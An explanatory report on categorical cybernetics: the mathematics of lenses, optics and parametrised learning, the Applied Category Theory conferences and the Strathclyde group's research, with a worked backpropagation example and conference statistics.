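# The Institutions Behind Categorical Cybernetics: Who They Are, Who Funds Them and How They Relate to AI Safety

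## What is categorical cybernetics, and which organisations work on it?

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied mathematics that studies systems which act, receive a response from their surroundings and adjust, such as a neural network in training or a player in a repeated game. Researchers in the field describe these systems with category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the maps between them and how those maps compose. The computer scientist Jules Hedges coined the term in 2019, after several years of work on a mathematical theory of games, according to his collaborator Matteo Capucci's *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023).

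Categorical cybernetics is part of applied category theory (ACT), the use of category theory outside pure mathematics. A few organisations work on it: a university group in Glasgow, two research institutes, a start-up and a conference series, along with a few offshoots. Some of them have taken money meant for AI safety research.

### Objects, maps and composition

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in the early 1940s to organise long calculations in algebra. A category has objects and maps, and each map runs from one object (its domain) to another (its codomain). If f runs from A to B and g runs from B to C, they compose into a map g∘f from A to C. Composition must satisfy two laws: how three successive maps are grouped makes no difference, and every object has an identity map that changes nothing when composed with another map.

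The definition doesn't specify what the objects and maps are. The objects can be sets and the maps functions between them, or the objects can be rows of loose wires and the maps circuits that join one row to another.

Composition works only when the output of one part is a valid input for the next. In the Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021), the mathematician David Jaz Myers illustrates this with school calculus. The function f(x) = 1/(1 − x²) has no value at x = 1, so applying it to the output of the constant function h(x) = 1 gives 1/0. Category theorists prevent this by making the domain part of the definition of f. The domain excludes 1 and −1, so f cannot be composed with h. Programmers get the same protection from data types, which let a compiler catch a mismatch before the program runs.

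People who build large systems from parts like this arrangement because it separates the inside of a part from its interface, meaning the places where it meets other parts. An engineer who knows the interfaces can join two components without studying the inside of either. The larger prize is to predict the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts, and for that category theorists use functors. A functor R translates one category into another and preserves composition:

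R(g∘f) = R(g)∘R(f)

Myers gives an electrical example. One category contains circuit diagrams, and another contains relations between the voltages and currents measurable at a circuit's terminals. A functor from diagrams to relations lets an engineer work out each sub-circuit separately and then compose the answers. The equation doesn't hold for every description of behaviour, and Myers counts finding one for which it does as a large part of the discipline's work.

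Researchers call this wider programme categorical systems theory. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) write that "no one can quite agree on what a 'system' is", and they see no need for agreement. Their candidates include differential equations, automata, circuit diagrams and Markov decision processes (models of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes). Categorical cybernetics studies systems that someone or something controls.

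### What "cybernetics" has meant

The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek *kybernetes*, a steersman, as the University of Cincinnati's *The Kybernao Papers* explain. The subject began around 1940 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Norbert Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow worked on predicting the behaviour of a system, with anti-aircraft fire as their test case. *Imperfect Knowledge Management* (2025) follows the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in tracing the idea of the negative feedback loop to that wartime problem.

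In a negative feedback loop, a departure from the desired state triggers an action that reduces the departure. The designer Hugh Dubberly gives the example of a float valve in *Systems Theory in Design* (2020). The float drops with the water level in a reservoir, which opens the inlet, and shuts the inlet when the water rises again.

Wiener defined cybernetics as the science of control and communication in machines and animals. *Evolving Intelligent Complex Systems via Intellicise Networks* (2026) singles out two people who developed it further: H. S. Tsien, who turned the ideas into an engineering discipline, and Ashby, who formulated the law of requisite variety. Ashby's law is roughly that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it has to counter.

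The name then fell out of favour. In *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, a 2022 post explaining what the CyberCat Institute's founders mean by the term, Hedges writes that proponents of cybernetics overhyped it in the 1960s and 1970s, after which the field broke up and its name became "an academic dirty word". Much of its subject matter survived under other names, such as control theory and computer science. The founders want to revive the word because they value the movement's habit of crossing disciplines and, Hedges admits, because the word is too cool to leave unused.

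He defines cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems". He also includes learning and strategic analysis because their mathematics overlaps heavily with that of control. Elsewhere on its website, the CyberCat Institute places the word's original meaning in the 1960s, about twenty years after Wiener and his colleagues began. The revival thus looks back more to the broad, interdisciplinary cybernetics of ecology and economics than to the early work on aiming guns.

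Other researchers define cybernetic systems differently. Capucci, in a set of lecture slides, describes them as "systems with control mechanisms and interactive feedback", which would include the float valve. Toby St Clere Smithe, then a theoretical neuroscientist at Oxford, gave a rule of thumb in *Cyber Kittens or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2020): "If it perceives and acts, then it is a cybernetic system". His main example was the brain.

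In practice, a shared tool unites the field more than any of these definitions does. Hedges limits the Institute's own work to processes in which some information appears to flow backwards. The best-known example is backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. His other examples include Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in the light of evidence) and value iteration (finding good decisions by working back from later rewards).

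### Lenses, optics and Para

The simplest mathematical description of a two-way process is a lens. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, define a lens from a pair of objects (A, A′) to a pair (B, B′) as two maps:

- a forward map f: A → B
- a backward map f*: A × B′ → A′

A lens has a forward map and a backward map. The forward map turns an input into an output. The backward map takes the original input and a response to the output, and produces a response to the input. Programmers used lenses to read and edit parts of a data structure long before machine-learning theorists used them. With a customer record, the forward map reads the address. The backward map takes the old record and a corrected address and returns a corrected record. It needs the old record because the address does not contain the customer's name.

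Now suppose a second lens, with maps g and g*, runs from (B, B′) to (C, C′). The two lenses compose as follows:

- forward: a ↦ g(f(a))
- backward: (a, c′) ↦ f*(a, g*(f(a), c′))

The backward line is evaluated from the inside out, starting with a response c′ that arrives at the far end. The map g* combines c′ with f(a), the value that g originally received, and produces a response in B′. Then f* combines that response with a, the value that f received. Responses therefore travel from right to left, in the opposite direction to the values.

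This rule uses the value a twice, so it assumes that values can be copied. An optic doesn't need that assumption. Its forward map produces an output and a leftover, called the residual, and its backward map takes the residual and the response. A lens is the special case in which the residual is a copy of the input. *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) notes that the extra generality requires heavier mathematical machinery.

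Neither construction has adjustable parameters, so Para adds them. Given a category, Para builds a new one in which a map from A to B consists of a parameter object P and a map P × A → B. The parameter might be the weights of a neural network or the strategy of a player. When two such maps compose, the result keeps both parameters. If f takes a parameter p and g takes a parameter q, the composite sends a to g(q, f(p, a)). A ten-layer network built this way therefore has ten sets of weights, one for each layer.

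Applying Para to lenses gives parametric lenses, in which the parameter also has a forward and a backward side:

- forward: P × A → B
- backward: P × A × B′ → P′ × A′

The backward map now sends two responses, one to whatever supplied the input and one to whatever controls the parameter. In *Para as a wreath product*, Capucci and Myers put this in control engineering terms by describing a cybernetic system as a plant (the thing under control) coupled to a controller.

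### A worked example

For example, suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y = wx, where w = 0.5, the input x = 2 and the correct answer t = 3. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is and equals half the squared error, ½(y − t)².

As a parametric lens, the model has the forward map (w, x) ↦ wx. Its backward map takes a signal s from the right and multiplies it by the derivatives of wx with respect to w and x, which gives s·x for the weight and s·w for the input. The loss is also a lens, and its backward map returns y − t when it receives the starting signal 1. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) also write the last component, gradient descent, as a lens. It passes the weight forward unchanged and, on the way back, subtracts from the weight a fixed fraction of the signal it receives. This fraction, the learning rate,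 is 0.1 here.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward through the model | 0.5 × 2 | y = 1 |
| Forward through the loss | ½ × (1 − 3)² | loss = 2 |
| Back through the loss | 1 − 3 | signal = −2 |
| Back through the model, to the weight | −2 × 2 | −4 |
| Back through the model, to the input | −2 × 0.5 | −1 |
| Gradient descent | 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) | new w = 0.9 |

With the new weight, the model predicts 1.8 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.72. Another round moves the weight to 1.14, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly right.

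The −1 sent back to the input becomes useful when x is itself the output of an earlier component. Suppose x = vu, with v = 2 and u = 1. The −1 enters this component from the right, and the component's backward map returns −1 × 1 = −1 for the weight v. Gradient descent then moves v from 2 to 2.1, without anyone having to differentiate the two-part model as a whole.

This is ordinary backpropagation, and it gives the same numbers as any textbook method. The categorical account also explains why the parts fit together. Pairing each map with its backward derivative is a functor from maps to lenses, and the equation R(g∘f) = R(g)∘R(f) is here the chain rule of calculus. Cruttwell and colleagues can therefore replace one component without changing the others. With a different loss, the same wiring becomes logistic regression, a standard classification method. They can also replace real numbers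 with the bits 0 and 1, which gives a learning procedure for Boolean circuits that flips bits instead of adjusting weights.

An open game, the building block of Hedges's theory of games, has the same structure, but the optimiser is replaced by a player who chooses a strategy based on the payoffs.

Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, in the slides *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, draw one diagram four times and change only the labels:

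| Setting | What travels backward | Parameter | What sets the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Gradients | Weights | Gradient descent |
| Games | Payoffs | Strategies | The players' choices |
| Variational inference (approximate Bayesian reasoning) | Observations and revised beliefs | Model parameters | An optimiser |
| Reinforcement learning | Estimates of value | Policies | Policy optimisation |

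Their central claim is that parametrised optics are the right setting for cybernetic processes in general. But a parametrised optic describes only one pass forward and one pass back, and in the paper that accompanies the slides, Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that the structure still lacks a feedback mechanism, which is central to cybernetics. Each application has to close the feedback loop in its own way. In machine learning, an update rule does this one step at a time, as in the example above. Game theorists usually skip the steps and look directly for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies that no player wants to change alone. The common diagram therefore shows how the parts connect, but further theory is needed to describe their behaviour over time. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) provides part of that theory, with a general treatment of optics that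 run repeatedly against an outside environment.

### The organisations

The CyberCat Institute works mainly on categorical cybernetics, which is also a major line of research in the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group at the University of Strathclyde. Hedges moved to Glasgow in 2020, the year Capucci began a doctorate there, and Bruno Gavranović had been working on categorical machine learning in the group since 2019. The three wrote the 2021 foundations paper at Strathclyde with Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel.

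The Topos Institute and the company Symbolica are less closely connected to categorical cybernetics. Topos shares the mathematics, above all categorical systems theory, but has wider aims, describing its purpose as building technologies "that enable cooperation across difference". Symbolica is linked to the field mainly through people. Gavranović co-wrote a position paper on categorical deep learning, a proposal to derive neural network architectures from algebraic structure. The mathematician John Baez (2025) recounts in *Category Theorists in AI* that the paper changed Symbolica's direction. The company then hired Neil Ghani, a Strathclyde co-author of the work on parametric lenses. Baez also lists Ghani and Hedges among the people at a newer Glasgow organisation, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (Glaive). Because a small number of people move between these organisations, counting the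 organisations overstates the size of the field.

| Organisation | Place | Legal kind | Known for | Tie to categorical cybernetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP group | Glasgow | Research group within the University of Strathclyde | The 2021 foundations paper | Major line of research |
| CyberCat Institute, also called the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics | European Union | Nonprofit organisation | The Open Game Engine, software for building and analysing games | Main business |
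| Topos Institute | Berkeley, California, with a UK branch | Nonprofit research institute | Categorical systems theory and software based on it | Shared tools |
| Symbolica | United States | Venture-funded company | Categorical deep learning | Shared people and tools |
| Glaive | Glasgow | Nonprofit limited company | Programming languages and type theories for checking AI systems | Shared people and tools |
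| Applied Category Theory conferences | A different host each year | Academic conference series | Bringing together researchers from across ACT | Venue for early talks and papers |

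## How did the Applied Category Theory conferences create a research community?

The Applied Category Theory (ACT) conference began as a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in spring 2018. Researchers were already using category theory in quantum physics, database theory, systems biology and programming languages, and the five organisers wanted people in one of these subjects to reuse methods from another. They also hoped to build "a more cohesive and collaborative ACT community", according to the Lorentz Center's event page, *Applied Category Theory*. Two of the four special tracks, on dynamical systems and on cognition and AI, were close to what became categorical cybernetics. The organisers planned a limited number of overview talks and a strong emphasis on discussion, according to the workshop's own site, *Applied Category Theory 2018*.

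A year later, in Oxford, the meeting became a refereed conference with 70 submitted papers. *Proceedings Applied Category Theory 2019* (Baez and Coecke, 2020) gives attendance as about 150, while *Applied Category Theory 2019 Talks* (Baez, 2019), a blog post from the week after the conference, gives it as about 120. The two chairs chose keynote speakers from the submissions instead of inviting established researchers, so that younger researchers could give the main talks.

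| Year | Host | Submissions | Accepted presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Lorentz Center, Leiden | – | – |
| 2019 | University of Oxford | 70 | – |
| 2020 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (online) | – | – |
| 2021 | University of Cambridge | – | 51 |
| 2022 | University of Strathclyde, Glasgow | 97 | 59 |
| 2023 | University of Maryland | 81 | 59 |
| 2024 | University of Oxford | 72 | 49 |
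| 2025 | University of Florida | – | 32 |
| 2026 | Tallinn University of Technology | – | 57 |

A dash means that the proceedings preface or conference site gives no total. The highest known number of submissions is 97, for Glasgow in 2022. That year's programme chairs, Master and Lewis (2023), described in *Proceedings Fifth International Conference on Applied Category Theory* a community returning "in full force" after COVID-19 disrupted two editions. Submissions then fell to 81 in 2023 (Staton and Vasilakopoulou, 2023, *Proceedings of the Sixth International Conference on Applied Category Theory 2023*) and 72 in 2024 (Johnson and Myers, 2025, *Proceedings Seventh International Conference on Applied Category Theory 2024*).

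The 2025 meeting in Florida was much smaller. *Proceedings Eighth International Conference on Applied Category Theory* (Hadzihasanovic and Lemay, 2026) reports 28 contributed talks, and the conference site, *8th International Conference on Applied Category Theory* (ACT 2025), also lists four software demonstrations. Without a figure for submissions, it is unclear whether fewer people applied or the referees rejected more of them. The organisers charged between $140 and $700 for registration and put only the keynotes and the community meeting on Zoom, whereas the three previous editions had streamed every talk. They also acknowledged that Florida's political climate and laws did not make LGBTQ+ people feel safe. Any of these things could have kept people away. Numbers recovered for the ninth edition, which *9th International Conference on Applied Category Theory (ACT) 2026* (ACT 2026) scheduled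 for 6 to 10 July at the university's Estonian Maritime Academy.

### Committees, tracks and proceedings

A steering committee looks for volunteers to host each edition and sets some general conditions. In February 2025, for example, it said it wanted all future organisers to live-stream the conference. The committee had four members when Spivak (2020) sent out that year's call for papers, *Applied Category Theory Conference (ACT2020)*. Three of them, John Baez, Bob Coecke and David Spivak, were still on the committee in 2026, when it had six members.

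A separate programme committee, which changes every year, reviews the submissions. Not counting a small panel for papers on teaching, the 2026 committee had 49 members, including Jules Hedges, Matteo Capucci and Jade Master of Strathclyde. Tom Leinster, also a member, commented under the announcement, *Applied Category Theory 2026* (2025), that the committee was bigger than half the conferences he had been to.

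Authors can submit a full paper of up to 12 pages, which the committee considers for both a talk and publication. They can also send a one- or two-page abstract for a talk only, often about work they have published elsewhere, or propose a software demonstration. ACT 2026's *Call for Papers* kept these options and added a track for teaching and communication. From 2022 to 2025, three committee members reviewed each submission.

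Accepted full papers go into Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science (EPTCS), which is free for authors and readers. Baez and Coecke picked it in 2019 because academics run it, and every later volume through 2025 has appeared there. The volumes cover only part of each conference, with 24 papers from 59 presentations in 2022, 16 from 49 in 2024 and 7 from 32 in 2025. A missing paper is weak evidence of a talk's quality, since the chairs in 2022 and 2023 both wrote that publication depended on the authors' choice.

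The founders of the conference series also set up a journal, *Compositionality*. In *ACT 2026*, a discussion on the community's online forum, Baez (2025) recalls that the original plan was to publish the proceedings there. Some of the journal's editors objected that the quick review suited to a 12-page conference paper would lower its standards. Most of the objectors were mathematicians, who tend not to take conference proceedings seriously, while most of their opponents were computer scientists, who often do. The compromise for 2026 was to invite expanded versions of some of the best papers for *Compositionality*, where referees would review them again.

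The new teaching track caused a sharper dispute. Elena Di Lavore, a member of the 2026 programme committee, wrote on the forum that nobody had told her about the track before the public announcement. She doubted that the committee had the expertise to judge research on teaching. Others signed an open letter to the steering committee, which kept the track but moved its papers to a companion volume. Mario Román then invited his colleagues on the programme committee to reconsider whether to keep serving. By March 2026 Baez was proposing that the business meeting in Tallinn decide the arrangements for 2027.

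Four years earlier, Hedges recalled in the same discussion, he had created the software track for Glasgow more or less on his own, without objection from the other organisers. But the teaching papers would be published, unlike the software demonstrations. Paweł Sobociński, who hosted the 2026 edition, thought that ACT had so far done a poor job of establishing itself as a quality venue, and worried that an ACT paper might end up as a "red flag" on a young researcher's CV. By 2026, then, people's careers depended partly on the conference's standing, which was not yet true of the discussion workshop in Leiden.

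Hedges thought the forum was where most applied category theorists talk to each other, and saw it as a problem that only one member of the steering committee read it regularly. Baez disagreed. He wrote that very few people at the Topos Institute, its UK branch or the British government's Safeguarded AI programme still posted there. He counted those three among the field's main employers, and guessed that their researchers were busy and already had enough colleagues to talk to. If he is right, the conference has become more important as a place for researchers from different employers to meet.

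### The Adjoint School

The founders ran a school alongside the conference from the start. They called it the Adjoint School, after adjoint functors, a standard way of pairing two translations between categories. Baez called the name "a bad pun" in *The Adjoint School* (2017). The first school had places for up to 16 doctoral students and postdocs. According to ILLC's *Applied Category Theory 2018 Adjoint School*, participants began with an online reading seminar in January 2018, then spent four days in Leiden working on research problems under four mentors. The workshop followed a few days later.

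Later schools kept this design. According to Di Lavore (2022), in *Call for applications*, the 2023 online seminar ran from February to July, and participants then met for a research week in Maryland just before the conference. The 2019 school in Oxford took place after the conference instead. In most years the groups present their results at the main conference, and the Florida programme included four such talks. A doctoral student at their first ACT conference can therefore already have a research project, several collaborators and a senior researcher who knows their work.

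Evidence for the school's effect comes mostly from people who run the series. Baez and Coecke wrote that many of the school's groups had gone on to publish. In *Adjoint School 2025*, Baez (2024) writes that a lot of the applied category theorists he knows got their start there. This is plausible for such a small field, but it is his impression, not a count.

### A venue for categorical cybernetics

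Hedges had spent years on open games before the Leiden workshop, so the conferences did not start categorical cybernetics, but they gave him and his colleagues a regular place to publish, with referees who knew the mathematics. At Oxford in 2019, Neil Ghani and three co-authors extended open games to mixed strategies, in which players choose at random between moves. Bruno Gavranović presented a paper on learning functors by gradient descent, the method in the worked example above. Hedges and Baez wrote up their impressions of all the talks for people who had not attended.

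Toby St Clere Smithe's *Cyber Kittens*, one of the first papers with "categorical cybernetics" in its title, appeared in the volume for the 2020 online meeting, *Proceedings of the 3rd Annual International Applied Category Theory Conference 2020* (2021). In 2021, Capucci and colleagues at Strathclyde presented their foundations paper at the Cambridge meeting. It appeared in *Proceedings of the Fourth International Conference on Applied Category Theory* (2022), whose editors noted that contributors had applied lenses to games, cybernetics and machine learning.

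In 2022 the conference came to Strathclyde. Its proceedings include a paper by Capucci on feedback in open games and one by Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto showing that value iteration can be written as the composition of optics. Other researchers contributed three more papers on optics, including one by James Hefford and Cole Comfort on quantum processes. The conference brought the Strathclyde group together with people who used the same construction for quite different reasons.

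David Jaz Myers gave a tutorial on lenses in 2023. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto returned in 2024 with their more general treatment of reinforcement learning, and Ghani contributed a paper on approximate game theory. By then, some organisations that had formed around this work were helping to pay for the meeting. Johnson and Myers list the CyberCat Institute, Symbolica and the Topos Institute among its sponsors.

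### Learning, games and control in 2025 and 2026

How much of the conference deals with these subjects today? The programmes for 2025 and 2026 allow a rough count. A presentation counts if its title or abstract gives its main subject as one of the following:

- machine learning or neural networks
- games between players with their own interests
- the control or stability of a system, including how an agent should act in its environment
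- the safety of AI systems

Each presentation counts once, and a passing mention of an application is not enough. The 2025 site gives only titles, while ACT 2026's *Accepted papers and talks* also has abstracts for nearly every entry.

| Main subject | 2025 (of 32) | 2026 (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0 | 2 |
| Games | 0 | 1 |
| Control | 2 | 5 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 (6%) | 8 (14%) |

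The two 2026 entries on learning are Gavranović's TensorType, software that checks the operations in a neural network before the program runs, and a project by Daniel Romero Schellhorn that combines neural networks with logic. Peter Streufert's entry on games defines a category of extensive-form games, which game theorists draw as trees of successive moves. The list changed slightly before the conference opened. *ACT 2026* (2026), on the personal site wal.sh, recorded 56 entries on 6 July, and Streufert's was no longer among them.

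The apparent rise between the two years may not be real. The 2025 entries can be judged only by their titles, and by that standard only six of the 2026 entries would count. A looser rule would also remove most of the difference, by adding four presentations to each year. The 2025 additions would be two on convex optimisation, one on language processing with quantum computers, and one that uses games to compare the behaviour of systems. The 2026 additions would be four on probabilistic inference and causal models, which machine-learning researchers also use. The totals would then be 6 of 32 in 2025 and 12 of 57 in 2026, or about a fifth of the programme in both years.

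The count leaves out some work by people in categorical cybernetics. Hedges, Dylan Braithwaite and Zanzi Mihejevs had two entries in 2026, one of them a demonstration of Polylang, a programming language whose functions are lenses. They designed it for any application of lenses, so it doesn't belong under a single subject. The talk *One rig to control them all* is about controlled operations in quantum and other circuits, though its title sounds relevant to categorical cybernetics.

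Control is the largest group in both years, and much of it comes from outside Glasgow. Joe Moeller of Caltech and Aaron Ames co-wrote four of the seven presentations, on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system runs, such as the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. An engineer who finds one has shown that the system is stable without solving its equations. Moeller and Ames describe it as a map from the system into a much simpler one already known to be stable, and they get different kinds of stability by changing the simpler system. One of their 2026 entries builds on lens-based categorical systems theory, which Myers helped develop. Myers and Capucci also had an entry on Lyapunov functions, about how to certify a large system from guarantees about its parts.

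Their abstract and one of Moeller and Ames's abstracts deal with "safety" in the control engineer's sense, in which a safe system never leaves a permitted set of states. No title in 2025 and no abstract in 2026 was mainly about AI safety, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends donations to AI safety work among other causes, supported the 2026 conference.

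## What has the Strathclyde group contributed?

The Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) group at the University of Strathclyde designs programming languages and studies the mathematics behind them. It began on 1 July 2008 within the Department of Computer and Information Sciences, according to the group's *People* page. From about 2019 some of its members also worked on categorical cybernetics. They wrote the field's 2021 foundations paper, spent two years on a harder version of its central construction and trained several of its researchers.

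### Types and programming languages

Much of the group's research concerns data types. Conor McBride, for example, works on dependent types, which can refer to particular values. An ordinary type might describe a list of numbers, while a dependent type can describe a list of exactly n numbers. A programmer can then write a function that reads the first number and accepts only lists with at least one entry. The compiler rejects any program that might pass it an empty list.

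Neil Ghani, one of the group's founders, used category theory to study data types long before he worked on games. He and Patricia Johann had a £440,000 project to develop software that guarantees other programs compute what their designers intended. *Verification system aims to guarantee software function*, an article in *The Engineer*, lists nuclear facilities and aeroplanes as possible uses. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder of such work, paid for the project.

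### How games met machine learning

Jules Hedges developed much of his theory of games at Oxford before he moved to Glasgow. Economists generally have to build a game-theoretic model as a single piece, and a small change in the situation can force large changes in the model. Hedges wanted them to assemble models from reusable parts, with software to help. UKRI's project summary, *A compositional approach to game-theoretic economic modelling*, proposed smart energy grids as a test case. Ghani was already collaborating with Hedges, and they wrote the 2018 paper *Compositional Game Theory* with two others.

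Bruno Gavranović began a doctorate on machine learning under Ghani in 2019. In 2020 he co-wrote *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally*, a paper on open games, with five Strathclyde colleagues. The University of Strathclyde's *Professor Neil Ghani* page lists it among Ghani's publications. Machine learning and open games had therefore begun to mix around the time Hedges and Matteo Capucci arrived in 2020. Capucci recalled this sequence in 2023, and the university's records of his and Gavranović's studentships are consistent with his account.

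### The 2021 foundations paper

By 2021 there were separate categorical theories of learners and of games, though both described the same kind of two-way process. The theory of open games treated a decision and the player who makes it as one thing, which made it hard to model games in which one player makes several decisions.

In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci and colleagues separated the decisions from the players. The decisions and the rules that connect them form a parametrised optic, a two-way process with an adjustable input called the parameter. The players are outside the optic but connected to its parameter, and they supply strategies and receive rewards.

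Each player has a selection relation, which records the choices that the player would accept in each situation. Let X be the set of possible choices and R the set of possible outcomes. A context is a function k: X → R that gives the outcome of every choice. The selection relation ε is a set of pairs (x, k), and it contains (x, k) when the player considers x a good choice in context k. A player who wants the highest possible payoff has the relation argmax, which contains (x, k) exactly when

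k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X

The context has to include the outcomes of choices the player doesn't make, because players in game theory compare their actual choice with the alternatives.

Suppose one player, with relation ε, chooses x and another, with relation δ, chooses y. Capucci and colleagues combine the two relations with an operation called the Nash product. The combined relation accepts the pair (x, y) if ε accepts x while y stays fixed, and δ accepts y while x stays fixed. If each player maximises their own payoff, this is the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium.

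Their worked example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table below uses standard payoffs. One column shows which outcomes two separate players accept, and the last shows what happens when a single player makes both decisions and maximises the total payoff.

| Moves | Payoffs | Total | Two players | One player making both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
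| C, C | 3, 3 | 6 | Rejected | Accepted |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 5 | Rejected | Rejected |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 5 | Rejected | Rejected |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 2 | Accepted | Rejected |

With two players, each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so the only accepted outcome is mutual defection. Capucci and colleagues give both decisions to one player by inserting an optic between the player and the game, which is itself unchanged. The optic passes the pair of moves forward to the game and sends the sum of the two payoffs back to the player. The accepted outcome then becomes mutual cooperation.

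They apply the same technique, reparametrisation, to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial images, and the discriminator gives each image a score, which should be low for real images and high for artificial ones. Training adjusts the generator's weights to lower the scores of its images and the discriminator's weights to raise them. Both networks receive the same training signal, so their update rules differ only in sign, with gradient descent for the generator and gradient ascent for the discriminator.

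The discriminator appears twice in the diagram of a GAN, once applied to artificial images and once to real ones, and it must have the same weights in both places. Another optic on the parameter side ensures this by copying one set of weights to both places in the forward pass and adding the two resulting gradients in the backward pass. Machine-learning researchers call this weight tying. It makes the two copies of the network act as one player, much as the optic in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives two decisions to one player.

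Learners and games therefore share the way a controller connects to the two-way process, but their controllers need different information. A gradient-descent optimiser needs only the local slope of the loss, while an argmax player needs the payoff of every available strategy.

### What the paper proved

The main new mathematics in the paper concerns selection relations. Capucci and colleagues found a new connection between these relations and optics, and used it to build a category in which the Nash product combines players. They also proved that the Nash product is compatible with optics. When an optic sits between each of two players and the game, applying the optics separately and then combining the players gives the same result as combining the players first and then applying the optics. Without this property, the predicted equilibria of a large game could depend on the order in which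 someone assembled it.

They also constructed a functor from their new games to the older open games, so every new game determines an open game. The reverse doesn't hold, which makes the new theory "more specific than open games". Hedges later summarised the relationship in a CyberCat Institute post, describing open games as "just parametrised lenses weighted by selection functions".

Much of the rest reorganises known results. Cruttwell and colleagues had already described backpropagation as a functor, and the answers to both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma follow from ordinary game theory. The description of GANs was the first in categorical terms, but it included no new training method or experiment. The central claim, that parametrised optics are the right setting for cybernetic processes, is a proposal about definitions, so it can't be proved like a theorem. Its value depends on how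 much later work fits it.

The Strathclyde group has contributed a fair amount. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* listed game theory, deep learning, two kinds of Bayesian inference and a way of building software servers as uses of the framework. Most of this work came from a small circle of collaborators, so it is weaker evidence that the framework is useful than adoption by outsiders would be.

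The 2021 paper also left some technical work undone. To keep the presentation short, Capucci and colleagues assumed that the order in which parameters are combined makes no difference, which they acknowledged is rarely true in practice. They believed the general case would work too, but didn't prove it. Their diagrams drew selection relations as if they were ordinary parts of the category, which they are not.

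*Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes* (Capucci and Myers, 2023) later made the controller's place more precise. It begins with a rule that assigns to every control interface the set of controllers that could be connected to it. This definition covers both games, where the controllers are selection functions, and gradient-based learning, where they are linear maps that turn a gradient into a direction in which to move the weights.

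Capucci had explained the need for more theory a year earlier. In his 2022 talk *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics*, he distinguished what a cybernetic system consists of from what it does. The foundations paper deals mostly with the first.

### The dependent optics problem

The group's most ambitious project after 2021 was an attempt to combine optics with dependent types. In a dependent lens, the type of the response can depend on the value sent forward. Suppose an app asks a bank's server for either an account balance or a list of recent payments. The response should be a number in the first case and a list in the second, and a dependent lens can record this in its types, which ordinary lenses and optics can't do.

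Optics don't rely on copying. *Compositional Active Inference I* explains why it is hard to combine this advantage with the explicit dependence of dependent lenses. Dependent lenses give priority to the forward map, because the forward value determines what kind of response can come back. Optics treat the two directions equally, and so lose that dependence. Dependent optics would combine the two constructions.

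Hedges, Capucci, Gavranović, Dylan Braithwaite and Eigil Rischel worked on the problem and wrote an early paper together, *Fibre optics* (2021). Capucci published another on his own in 2022. Pietro Vertechi then published *Dependent Optics* in the proceedings of the conference that the Strathclyde group had hosted in Glasgow. *On a fibrational construction for optics, lenses, and Dialectica categories* (2024) cites all three papers. *Compositional Active Inference I* describes dependent optics as powerful but uses dependent lenses because they are simpler.

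Hedges writes in the CyberCat Institute's *Dependent optics II* (2025) that the team worked as hard as they could on the problem for two years, and found so many false solutions that "we solved dependent optics!" became a running joke. He says they did eventually solve it, but by then they no longer had "the ability, energy and motivation" between them to write the paper.

The solution circulated through talks, including a seminar that Hedges gave in early 2025. That October he started a series of blog posts to turn it from folklore into "merely grey literature". He began with part II because the introduction was among the hardest parts to write, and he no longer knew how to explain adequately why the problem was so difficult. The team had yet to work out how their construction related to Vertechi's.

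Part II rebuilds ordinary optics by a route that Hedges says extends to the dependent case. It has two steps:

1. Start with adaptors. An adaptor from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) is a forward map X → Y and a separate backward map Y′ → X′. No information passes from one to the other.
2. For every map m: M → M′, add a new piece that takes a value in M from the forward pass and returns m's output, in M′, to the backward pass. In a diagram, this piece is a wire that turns round.

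An optic is then an adaptor with one of these turning wires, which carries the residual from the forward pass to the backward pass. In the customer-record example, the residual is the old record.

A theorem by Claudio Hermida and Robert Tennent guarantees that this procedure adds only the requested pieces and whatever follows from them. Hedges uses it to show that the result is the usual category of optics. To obtain dependent optics, he needs a suitable category of dependent adaptors and a suitable collection of turning wires. When copying is possible, the result should match the known category of dependent lenses.

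Part II states this goal and leaves the construction to later posts, so in October 2025 outsiders still had no complete written proof to check. Hedges expected that even one very minor part of the remaining work would take weeks. The group seems to have been better at generating and sharing ideas than at finishing papers, though this judgment rests on one participant's account of one unusually hard problem.

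### Doctoral theses and later careers

The programme trained several doctoral students, three of whom had passed the oral examination for their doctorates by the end of 2025.

| Author | Thesis | Supervisors | Viva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Gavranović | *Fundamental components of deep learning: a category-theoretic approach* | Neil Ghani | September 2023 |
| Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto | *Categorical Models in Control Theory and Reinforcement Learning* | Jules Hedges | July 2025 |
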